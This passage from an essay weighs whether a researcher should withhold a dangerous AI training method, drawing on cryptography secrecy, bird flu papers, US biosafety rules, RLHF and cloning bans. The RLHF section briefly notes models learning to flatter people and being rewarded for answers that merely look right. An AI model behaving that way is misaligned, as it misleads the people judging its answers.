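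Some secrets lasted much longer. In 1974 designers at IBM knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, but kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Academics published it around 1990. There may be other secret methods that outsiders still haven't found. A list of known cases would omit these and so make secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

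The NSA was alarmed by the academic work of the 1970s and wanted to see papers before publication. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary scheme in which researchers would send their papers to the agency, which could ask for changes that authors were free to refuse. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought even this was too much control.

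Researchers did submit papers, but the NSA seldom objected, and cryptography continued to develop in public. Its objections didn't always keep a paper from spreading. In 1989, the NSA didn't want Xerox to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on fast encryption, and Xerox agreed to hold it back. But copies were already circulating, and the activist John Gilmore posted one on the internet.

Breit's committee and the NSA both depended on researchers' consent. Physicists in 1940 mostly agreed with Breit about the danger and trusted him because he was one of them. Many cryptographers thought the public needed good codes and that the NSA wanted to read people's messages. A voluntary scheme for AI would be more like the NSA's, because AI researchers disagree about whether faster progress is dangerous.

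### How much time is a 30% saving worth?

Ruth's saving is worth about four months of progress if efficiency improves threefold a year without her, the rate in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. If it improves by a factor of *g* each year, her method is worth

ln(1/0.7) ÷ ln(*g*) years.

At sixfold a year, this is only about two and a half months.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, and across that range Ruth's saving equals two and a half to seven months of progress. In early 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that the growth was fourfold a year. The rate may have risen since then.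 If efficiency was growing threefold a year and AI assistance now fits two years of progress into one, it grows ninefold a year, and Ruth's saving equals only two months.

Ruth's silence delays dangerous systems by four months only if nobody else finds the method before those systems arrive.

Suppose dangerous systems would arrive in 36 months if nobody had the method and in 32 if everybody had it now. Ruth withholds it, but another group publishes the same method in month 12. Companies adopt it, and their training is then as efficient as if Ruth had published at the start. Dangerous systems still arrive in month 32, so Ruth hasn't delayed them, though she has made AI less capable for a year, which may be worth something.

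We can average over the uncertainty about rediscovery. Suppose that others are equally likely to find the method in any month, given that they haven't already, and that they take *m* months on average. If dangerous systems are *T* months away without the method and the method is worth *d* months, Ruth's expected delay is

*m* × (e^(−(*T* − *d*)/*m*) − e^(−*T*/*m*)).

With *d* at 3.9 months, this gives the following results.

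| Average time until others find the method | Expected delay if danger is 1 year away | Expected delay if danger is 3 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 23 days | Less than 1 day |
| 1 year | 52 days | 7 days |
| 3 years | 90 days | 46 days |

These figures leave out any lasting effect of the earlier saving. Cheaper training could attract investors in the meantime, or give companies better models to help with their next round of research. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to its use of its own AI, so this effect could be large, and it would make withholding the result more valuable than the table indicates. On the other hand, Ruth's method may not work on the biggest models, in which case withholding it would delay nothing.

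Withholding a training method does the most good when dangerous systems are close and other groups would take a long time to rediscover the method. A researcher who thinks dangerous systems are ten years away has little reason to hide a method that ten other groups are likely to find next year, but would have much more reason if they expected those systems next year.

### How fast have AI companies caught up?

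The best-known recent test is OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI announced it in September 2024 but withheld the training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, with a paper explaining its training method.

OpenAI gave rivals a strong hint by announcing that its approach worked, whereas GCHQ made no such announcement. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers, so DeepSeek may not have caught up entirely through rediscovery. A company that sells access to a model can reveal some of what its methods produced, even if it keeps the methods secret.

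*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives more general figures, citing tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In July 2026 the institute reported that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

These numbers don't measure how long a particular method stays secret, because a rival may match a model's performance with different methods or more computing power. To match Ruth's 30%, for instance, a company could spend 43% more. A particular trick could therefore stay secret for years without giving its owner a visible lead. But if Ruth cares about when dangerous abilities spread rather than who knows her trick, the four to seven months is more relevant. It suggests that keeping a method from rivals delays them by months, at least when they are well funded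 and looking for the same thing.

### Who waits?

Withholding a result can delay some people more than others, which an average delay doesn't show. Commey's paper models the release of a trained AI model that people could use for attack or defence. If the developer withholds it, "sophisticated adversaries", such as a hostile state, can build, steal or buy something similar. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, can also look for a substitute. Opportunists mostly lack these options, so they wait longest.

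Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of getting an adequate substitute at any moment, independently of the other. His illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, adversaries have a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−0.95), or 61%, and defenders with probability 50%. Releasing the model immediately therefore adds 39 percentage points to the adversaries' chance of having it by then and 50 points to the defenders', so in this example withholding it holds back defenders more.

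The conclusion reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries. When Commey sets the rate at 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders after a year. Even when adversaries find substitutes faster, they may gain more from release if the model is much more useful for attack than for defense.

The model also covers giving selected defenders a copy first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This works only if the defenders put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average and adversaries just over a year. With a one-year window before release, defenders succeed in about 70% of cases. If defenders need two years and adversaries only three months, the figure falls to 11%, and a longer window hardly helps.

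Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. He counted misuse by opportunists, the drawback of not being able to recall a model, and benefits such as privacy. Open release with safeguards did best in 44% of the combinations, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanent restriction in 18%, and open release with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages aren't probabilities. Permanent restriction's share rose to 32% when he widened the ranges of his assumptions and fell to 8% when he narrowed them.

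Commey says that nobody has measured the rates. He also assumes that a developer can stick to its plan, that a substitute either works or doesn't, and that no single event helps both groups at once. The last assumption is weak because a leak or a foreign release could give everyone a substitute at the same time. The paper is useful mostly because it makes people who claim that secrecy gains time say whom they expect to delay.

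For Ruth, the model needs different groups. She most wants to slow down the large AI companies, but they are also the most likely to find her method without her. University safety researchers, who could use cheaper experiments, would probably take longer to find it, so her silence would probably delay them more. That doesn't mean she should publish, because a company with a thousand times the budget can do far more with a 30% saving. She might think it worth holding up many harmless people to slow a few dangerous ones by a month, but she should acknowledge that the harmless people would probably wait longer.

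### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Joliot might have said in April 1939 that someone else would soon publish the same result, and many AI researchers say this now. The claim is partly about harm. If another group will post the same method in two months, Ruth's paper can bring any harm forward by at most two months.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the possibility that another researcher, facing the same choice, would publish the result anyway. They suggest asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They treat the excuse that a paper adds only a little to existing work in the same way. They do accept that it matters whether a potential attacker would discover the knowledge himself.

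Small papers can add up to a large advance. Suppose a hundred groups each find a 1% improvement in training efficiency, and each correctly reasons that 1% won't matter. If the improvements can be combined, training becomes 1.01^100, or about 2.7, times more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, that is about eleven months of progress.

When several groups make the same discovery, the excuse that someone else will publish it anyway can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose ten groups have Ruth's method, and all of them would rather that nobody published it. If each expects another group to publish and decides that silence is pointless, all ten will publish, and their predictions will come true only because they acted on them.

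Something like this happened in 1939, when the French found it hard to believe that others would hold back their results. But the Columbia group had already asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers, and the Washington group had promised to cooperate. The only other people doing the experiment were waiting for Joliot's answer. He had reasons for his mistake, since the news report was wrong and Fermi's letter hadn't mentioned secrecy, but he published, and Columbia published because he had.

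An obvious objection is that Ruth can decide only for herself. If nobody else follows her rule, she bears its disadvantages and gets very little of its benefit. Fermi made roughly this point when the first French paper appeared, and saw no sense in withholding what was no longer a secret. Szilard replied that the French would eventually have to stop publishing too, because otherwise Columbia could read their results without sharing its own. He never got to test this, but it was a real reason to think one group's silence might change another's behaviour. Ruth has less to bargain with, because most of the companies she worries about don't publish their best methods anyway.

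Their secrecy also weakens the excuse. People often confuse "someone else will find it" with "someone else will publish it". If a company finds the method and keeps it secret, only that company trains more efficiently, whereas all of them do if Ruth posts it. Without her post, the nine groups that haven't found it might need another year, or might never look.

Shevlane and Dafoe's question is useful for deciding which rule Ruth should argue for, but it's a poor way to predict what her own silence will achieve. She could want every group to withhold large efficiency gains and still estimate that if only she does so, dangerous systems will be delayed by a week. Whether that delay justifies not publishing depends partly on the paper's other effects.

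Szilard's proposal to Paris offers a compromise. He asked the French to delay publication if others did the same, but to submit their papers anyway so that the dates were on record. Ruth could likewise deposit her paper, offer to hold it for as long as other groups hold theirs, and release it if one of them publishes. Szilard needed a few telegrams in 1939 because he knew which laboratories could do the experiment, but Ruth would have to reach people she can't identify, many of whom work for companies that forbid them to answer.

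## Does publication help protection more than harm?

Suppose nobody else will find Ruth's method for three years. Publishing it now would substantially help both people who might do harm with it and people trying to prevent that harm, so she needs to know which group it would help more.

Shevlane and Dafoe built their framework to answer whether publishing a result helps protection more than harm. They took the phrase "offence-defence balance" from the study of war, where it means how easy attacking is compared with defending, and applied it to a single piece of knowledge. They left out the ordinary benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a result that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing.

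### What attackers and defenders gain

Publication gives nothing new to attackers who would have found the knowledge themselves or got it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A government's propaganda office may be able to reinvent a text generator, but many petty fraudsters can't.

Publication also helps defenders less if they would have made the discovery themselves. For example, a paper explaining how to detect a new kind of fake account adds little protection if Facebook's engineers would have worked it out on their own. Similarly, there is little point in warning about a technology with only one obvious abuse, since defenders will have thought of it already.

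The effect of a publication also depends on whether readers can use it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without years of training and an expensive laboratory. Knowledge meant for one side may also help the other, as when the design of a detector shows people how to evade it. But some knowledge helps only one side. The blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium could help someone make a nuclear weapon, but it wouldn't help anyone build a better shelter against one.

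The remaining factors concern only the defence: whether publication will get more people working on a solution, whether a good solution exists or the weakness is built into the system, and how hard it would be to spread the solution to everybody who needs it. A website's owner can repair the site for all its users at once, but nobody can change the habits of a billion people at once.

### Software flaws and master keys

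Software does well on nearly all of these counts. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers may well find the flaw themselves, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. People who find flaws therefore usually tell the software's maker first and the public later. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

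An invented example shows how the factors trade off. A program on a million computers has a flaw, and attackers who know about it will break into every unpatched computer. If the researcher who found the flaw tells nobody, there is a 30% chance that attackers will find it, so the expected number of break-ins is 300,000. If she tells the maker and publishes once 90% of the computers are patched, attackers will certainly learn of the flaw, but they can break into only the remaining 100,000 computers.

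Now suppose the flaw is in a million door locks, and publication would persuade only 5% of owners to replace them. Silence still has an expected cost of 300,000 break-ins, but publication leads to 950,000. If *p* is the share of targets that publication gets protected and *q* is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway, publishing reduces break-ins when

*p* + *q* > 1.

This assumes that every attacker can use the published knowledge and that nobody fixes anything without publication. Even if a software maker issues a patch without explaining it, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Some makers would also put off the repair indefinitely if they didn't face a deadline.

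The lock example is based on a real case from 2003, when the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. Building owners find master keys useful, and the locks would have had to be changed by hand, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe describe this as a clash of cultures, since Blaze came from computer security, where researchers are expected to publish flaws.

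| | Software flaw | Master-key flaw | New pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often | Possibly | Seldom, without expert help |
| Could they use it? | Easily, once someone writes the code | Easily | Only with skill and equipment |
| Is there a defence? | A patch, often within weeks | Giving up master keys | Sometimes none (there is no HIV vaccine) |
| What does it cost to spread? | Little | A lot | A lot, even if a vaccine exists |

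Even in software, people don't always install a defence in time. Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017, but in May a program called WannaCry used it to lock up more than 200,000 computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch, including many in British hospitals. The US National Security Agency had known about the flaw and kept it secret for its own use, but that secrecy failed when somebody stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting it.

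### The bird flu papers

Biologists have more reason to withhold results, but they rarely do. In February 2003, after the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed five Americans, a group of journal editors and scientists agreed in a joint statement that papers should contain enough detail for others to repeat the work. They also accepted that an editor might occasionally decide that a paper could do more harm than good, and that it should then be changed or not published, but they didn't define how much danger was too much.

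The hardest test came in 2011, with two papers on the bird flu virus H5N1. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever spread between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the virus and found that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

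Supporters of publishing argued that it would help health officials watch for similar changes in wild viruses and lead governments to take the threat of a pandemic more seriously. Critics feared that the papers would help somebody make the virus deliberately, or that more laboratories would start such work and one would have an accident.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced the recommendation on 20 December 2011. It wasn't binding, and before following it, the editor of *Science* wanted to know how scientists with a legitimate need would get the missing details.

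On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which ended up lasting a year. In February a group made up largely of flu specialists met at the World Health Organization and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. It now thought the papers wouldn't immediately enable misuse. Fouchier had clarified that his airborne virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had thought, and the board had heard new evidence that the findings would help with surveillance. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained to the government that the meeting had been set up to favour publication.

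There was also no system for sharing the details with only some scientists, and American export and freedom-of-information laws made it difficult to set one up. The board therefore could not limit access as it had originally planned, and had to choose between publishing everything and withholding useful information from people who might need it.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he could send his to *Science*, which published it in June.

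The dispute delayed the papers by some months and led to added explanations, but both appeared with their methods. It also shows that a list of factors settles little. All 18 voters had the same two manuscripts and could ask the same questions, yet a third still thought one paper was too dangerous to publish.

### The botulinum sequence

In October 2013 two researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They withheld the genetic sequence because existing antitoxins did not seem to work against the toxin.

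Other laboratories later found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and a standard antitoxin did neutralise it. The sequence was public by 2015.

The researchers had a specific reason for withholding the sequence, which no longer applied once there was a known defence. But the reason turned out to be mistaken, and without the sequence it was harder for outsiders to find the mistake. To copy this rule, Ruth would have to name a finding that would make her method safe to publish, such as a reliable way to control very capable systems. That could take decades or never happen.

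### Giving data to some people and not others

The biosecurity board's original plan needed someone to decide who could see the details. In October 2025, *Science* accepted such an arrangement for a study of AI protein design led by Microsoft researchers. The paper is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, holds some of its data and software.

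Anyone who wants the restricted material has to say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. Reviewers assess the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The material is divided into tiers, with stricter conditions for the more hazardous ones. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for the arrangement. The arrangement also allows for releasing material that no longer seems dangerous and for transferring all of it to another body if the non-profit closes.

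This answers part of Rowan Zellers's worry about being alone in setting the rules for Grover, since a third party decides and the researchers don't have to vet their own critics. It will work only as well as the reviewers do, and one example over about a year isn't enough to judge them. It suits a study that is still useful without the restricted data, but Ruth's paper would be almost empty without the method.

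### American rules on dangerous biology

The first US policy on "dual use research of concern" appeared in March 2012, in the same week that the board reconsidered the bird flu papers. A second policy, in 2014, gave universities and other institutions duties of their own. That year the government paused funding for some experiments that could make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 after adopting a separate review for research on possible pandemic pathogens.

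A 2024 policy combined the two systems. Institutions had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. But the day before, the President signed an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

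The US Government's replacement policy, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven broad ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. A new independent body must review borderline proposals before an agency can fund them. Scientists who unexpectedly get a dangerous result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

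Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the policy change and took the ban to cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objections that the categories were too broad and that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer would rather have spent money on safer laboratories and training.

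The new policy moves the main decision from the end of the research to the beginning. In 2011 the experiments were finished and several people knew the results before the board saw either paper. Under the 2026 rules, reviewers can require changes to the experiment, and the plan for reducing the experiment's risks may include warning journals before they receive the manuscript. Purely computational work is exempt, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. Instead, the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

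The rules weren't fully in place by late 2026. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had flagged some projects as potentially dangerous. Its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept those projects on hold until the agency issued its own requirements, which were due by 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a list with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for the requirements.

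### Does review change what gets published?

Reviewing papers for danger seems to have changed very little of what biologists publish. The American Society for Microbiology's journals received about 14,000 manuscripts in 2002 and sent only two to its publications board for further review. In 2005 the biosecurity board reviewed a paper on a reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, which killed tens of millions of people, and supported publishing it.

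David Resnik and colleagues surveyed biomedical journals in 2011, and 155 (39%) replied. Fewer than 8% of these had a written policy on dual-use research, and about 6% had reviewed any such research in the previous five years. Journals with a policy were perhaps more likely to reply, so the true share with one may be even lower.

This could mean that dangerous papers are rare, that editors don't recognise them, or that editors nearly always publish them. The figures also leave out researchers who dropped a risky project or never wrote it up. If the rules worked mainly by discouraging people early on, journals would reject hardly any papers, and their records would look much the same as if the rules did nothing.

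### Misuse of AI

Shevlane and Dafoe thought publication was less likely to help defenders in AI than in computer security, and that it would make security worse in "a significant fraction of cases". AI often imitates people, so it exploits the ways people normally deal with each other. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. Recognising colleagues by voice is a useful and deeply ingrained habit, and nobody can patch it as they would software. A company could try to detect artificial speech, but it would have to monitor every call and tolerate false alarms.

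They called this analysis preliminary, and it fits some uses of AI better than others. A head start for defenders, like the one Anthropic gave with Mythos, would help much less with a program that fakes voices.

They also recommended judging a line of research by what it will lead to, because a single paper's weaknesses may not last. In 2019 some people thought GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because its text was hard to steer, but other researchers soon built models that were easier to steer. Judging research this way makes it harder to excuse a capability advance because today's models can't do much damage. It also makes the assessment much more speculative, as Nate Soares found when he tried to guess what MIRI's ideas might lead to.

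### Defence against a faster race

Ruth fears what her method will do when it works as intended, not what criminals will do with it. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework could cover unintended harm if careless users, or people who put other goals ahead of safety, replaced attackers. But repairing the technology, a key remedy for accidents, doesn't address Ruth's fear, because her method wouldn't be malfunctioning.

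The defenders are also hard to identify in AI research. In computer security, the people who write patches are usually different from the people who break into banks. But a large AI company employs both the staff who make its models more capable and the staff who try to keep them under control, and both groups would read Ruth's paper at the same time.

Defence could mean better ways to control or monitor a model, better evidence for governments, or an agreement to slow down. A cheaper training method would not help with an agreement and would make limits on computing power harder to enforce. It would help safety researchers mainly by letting them train more models on the same budget.

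That might be enough in principle. Suppose dangerous systems are 36 months away, or 32 if Ruth publishes. Safety researchers would have to work 12.5% faster (36 ÷ 32 = 1.125) to get as much done in the shorter time. Ruth's method lets them train 43% more models for the same money. If training models makes up a fraction *s* of safety research and the rest goes no faster, publication breaks even when

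0.43 × *s* = 0.125,

which is when *s* is about 29%. Below that, safety research loses more from the earlier deadline than it gains from cheaper experiments.

Nobody has measured this fraction. Much safety research involves studying models that are already trained or thinking about what to test, and Ruth's method doesn't speed up either. Capability researchers train models constantly, so they would probably benefit more. The calculation favors secrecy in one respect, because it leaves out the chance that somebody else would find the method in the meantime. Including that chance would mean publication brings both the harm and the benefit forward by less, so the fraction needed to break even would stay about the same.

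### The dispute over human feedback

RLHF, which trains a model on people's preferences, is a better test than Ruth's method because it began as safety research and its developers published it. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, led by Paul Christiano, used it to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. A good backflip is hard to define with a formula, so a person compared about 900 pairs of short clips and picked the better one in each. The program learned to predict these choices and adjusted the figure's movements to fit the predicted preferences.

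OpenAI later applied the technique to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, this extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3 originally.

People who consider RLHF a safety success can point out that it does extremely well on the last two factors in the framework. It prevented many of the rude, useless or dangerous answers that earlier models gave, and it was so cheap that nearly every developer adopted it. It also gave researchers a method to improve on, because they could study its failures, such as models learning to flatter people, and try to build methods that avoided them.

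Critics reply that RLHF spread because it made models worth paying for. If a small model can please customers more than one a hundred times its size, that looks a lot like a capability advance. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 brought enormous investment into the field. The critics also doubt that the protection will last. RLHF rewards answers people approve of, so when people can't tell whether an answer is right, it rewards answers that look right. That will happen most often with systems more capable than the people judging them, which are the systems Ruth fears.

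Christiano answered some of this in January 2023. He thought RLHF hadn't mattered much to companies' profits up to then, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also thought companies would have developed the technique anyway as it became more valuable, and that researchers needed to get simple methods working before they could make progress on harder alignment problems.

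His first point weakens both sides' arguments. If imitation would have made chatbots nearly as attractive to customers, RLHF didn't speed up the race much. But imitation would probably also have made them nearly as polite and careful, so RLHF didn't add much safety to those early products either. The case for publishing it then depends mostly on the later research it made possible, such as Constitutional AI, and on whether that research will still work on much more capable models.

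Publishing RLHF probably did more good than harm where ordinary misuse is concerned, since it helped developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests. The net benefit is much less clear for someone who fears an AI race. The case for publishing Ruth's method is weaker on both counts, because the method wouldn't make any model better behaved and would help safety researchers only by lowering the cost of experiments they could already run.

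## Can a field agree not to do the work?

Refusing to do research is a different choice from refusing to publish it. Ruth wouldn't have to decide whether to publish her training method if she had never looked for one. MIRI did research for years and kept most of it private. In 2024, by contrast, some biologists who feared "mirror life" stopped working on it, and their group published 299 pages on why it was dangerous.

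If researchers refuse to do the work, there is no result to steal or leak. But everyone also loses the work's potential benefits, and one person's refusal achieves little if the rest of the field carries on. Biologists have therefore tried to refuse collectively, over recombinant DNA, human cloning, heritable genome editing and mirror life. They gave up very different amounts of research, and not every refusal held.

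### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues were alarmed, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking everyone to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

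The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the pause, even though the experiments were cheap and easy to hide. But the scientists had given up only a few months of work, and they expected to resume it. They had more reason to break the guidelines once they were competing to be first. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the agency hadn't yet approved. By their own account, they destroyed the results and started again.

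### Dolly and the American commission

The refusal to clone humans has lasted much longer. In February 1997 Ian Wilmut's team at the Roslin Institute announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. They had taken the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell, put it into an egg whose nucleus had been removed, and implanted the resulting embryo in another ewe. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 such eggs. In principle a doctor could try to clone a person the same way.

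Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, recalled that in March he had banned federal funding for cloning human beings and urged private laboratories to observe the ban voluntarily. He also asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for advice. In June the commission concluded, in *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997), that trying to create a child by cloning was morally unacceptable for the time being, mainly because the technique wasn't safe.

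The commission wanted the funding ban to continue and professional societies to declare any attempt to clone a child irresponsible and unprofessional. It also asked Congress to outlaw attempts in private clinics, but only for three to five years, after which legislators would have to decide whether they still needed the law. The commission left open whether cloning a child would be wrong if it were safe. It thought "time is an ally" because waiting would bring more evidence from animals and more public debate.

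It asked for a ban only on creating a child by cloning, and wanted any law to leave scientists free to clone animals, cells and stretches of DNA. Most scientists could therefore obey without giving up anything they were doing.

In 2001 the House of Representatives voted to ban all human cloning, including the cloning of embryos for stem-cell research, but the Senate never passed the ban. According to The New Atlantis' *Appendix* on state laws, seven states clearly prohibited cloning both for research and to produce children, ten prohibited only cloning to produce children, and federal law only restricted funding.

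### What the animal cloners had learned

In January 2001 two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori of Italy and Panos Zavos of the United States, announced that they would clone babies for infertile couples. The best-known reply came two months later from Jaenisch and Wilmut (2001), who had both cloned animals. In *Don't Clone Humans!*, they wrote that at best a few percent of cloned animal embryos survived to birth, and many of those died soon afterwards. They saw no reason to expect better results in people. They also opposed copying a person for social and ethical reasons, but their immediate objection was that the doctors had ignored what happened to the animals.

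Wilmut was thinking of a lamb born at his institute in December 2000. It could run about normally, but it panted day and night, and the staff eventually put it down. Science News' *Dolly Was Lucky* reported that its lungs hadn't developed properly. "What would Antinori do if he produced a cloned child like that?" Wilmut asked, as quoted in *Dolly's 'dad' says no to human cloning* (Meek, 2001). The doctors claimed they could screen embryos for defects before implanting them. Wilmut replied that no clinic could check all of an embryo's genes, and he thought it might take 50 years to make cloning reliable.

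Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at MIT, had learned about the problem from cloned mice. He told MIT Technology Review that he had an obligation as a scientist to warn people. He thought cloning cut short basic biological processes and that better technique would therefore never produce normal offspring. Both men could judge the danger to a human child without having tried to clone one, which matters for who counts as an expert.

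Neither of them gave up much by opposing human cloning, though. Wilmut argued in *The Case for Cloning Humans* for cloning human embryos as a source of stem cells, and Jaenisch supported this too. In 2001 Wilmut worried that an attempt to clone a baby would cause a backlash against this research, so refusing to clone babies would have protected work he valued. That doesn't weaken his argument about the lamb, but we can't learn much from his example about whether scientists will give up something they want.

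### Claims without babies

Several people claimed to have broken the refusal to clone humans, but none proved it. *Antinori Clones a Claim* (Shanks, 2009) lists Antinori's announcements in order. In April 2002 he said that one woman was pregnant with a clone, then later that three were, and in June that five were. In December he promised a birth in Belgrade the following month. In March 2009 he claimed to have cloned three people nine years earlier, which would have been before he announced that he was going to try.

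Zavos had broken with Antinori long before. According to Progress Educational Trust, a British genetics charity, Zavos said that Antinori had no clones, no laboratory, no patients and no doctors to help him.

The most famous claim came from Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian movement, whose members believe that scientists from another planet created life on Earth. On 27 December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve and promised proof by 5 January. Michael Guillen, a former television science editor, assembled a team to test her DNA in laboratories that wouldn't know which samples came from whom. The Los Angeles Times' *Claim of Cloned Baby Appears to Be a Hoax* (2003) reported that the team never got access to the family and that Clonaid hadn't shown that the child existed. Clonaid had also claimed five pregnancies from ten women, a better rate than any fertility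 clinic could achieve.

Zavos's own later claim is harder to dismiss. In 2009 he said that he had cloned 14 human embryos and put 11 of them into four women, but that none of the pregnancies succeeded. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *Doctor attempts to clone people* thought he could probably make such embryos, although the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had seen no evidence that he had. If each embryo had a 3% chance of becoming a live baby, 11 embryos would produce no babies about 72% of the time (0.97^11 ≈ 0.72). So Zavos may well have tried to clone people despite the field's refusal and failed, in which case the lack of cloned babies that people credit to ethics is partly due to the biological difficulty of cloning.

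Cloning human embryos did become possible, and researchers in Oregon published a method in 2013. Human Genetics Alert, a British campaign group, called publication "irresponsible in the extreme". The researchers had reassured people that cloned human embryos probably wouldn't develop into babies, because nobody had managed to clone a monkey. The campaigners dismissed this as conjecture. Less than five years later, in January 2018, scientists in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys, so the researchers' reason no longer held.

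In *'A real mystery'*, Greely (2020) asked why nobody had announced a new effort to clone a baby. The law couldn't fully explain it, because many countries had never banned cloning and the rules had barely changed in two decades.

### Many bans and no treaty

Governments that did act agreed on banning the cloning of babies, but on little else. *Variations and voids* (2004), a survey of thirty countries, found that no two had adopted identical rules. Before Dolly was born, Spain and Sweden had passed laws that covered cloning. Britain banned the cloning of babies in 2001 but licensed the cloning of embryos for research, while Thailand had no law on cloning. By 2007 more than 50 countries had banned attempts to make human clones, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*.

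The United Nations began working towards a treaty on human cloning in 2001. Governments broadly agreed that nobody should clone a baby, but many wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for research as well. In 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter for two years, the United Nations reported. Delegates later settled for a non-binding declaration.

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 countries absent. It asked governments to ban every kind of human cloning insofar as it was "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Britain, China and India opposed cloning babies but voted against the declaration because people could read it as a ban on embryo research too. According to the UN record of the debate, Singapore's delegate said that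 countries still unanimously opposed cloning babies and complained that the plan for a treaty had been "hijacked".

Governments that wanted to ban dangerous AI could make the same mistake by combining a rule that nearly everyone accepts with one that many don't.

### Editing embryos

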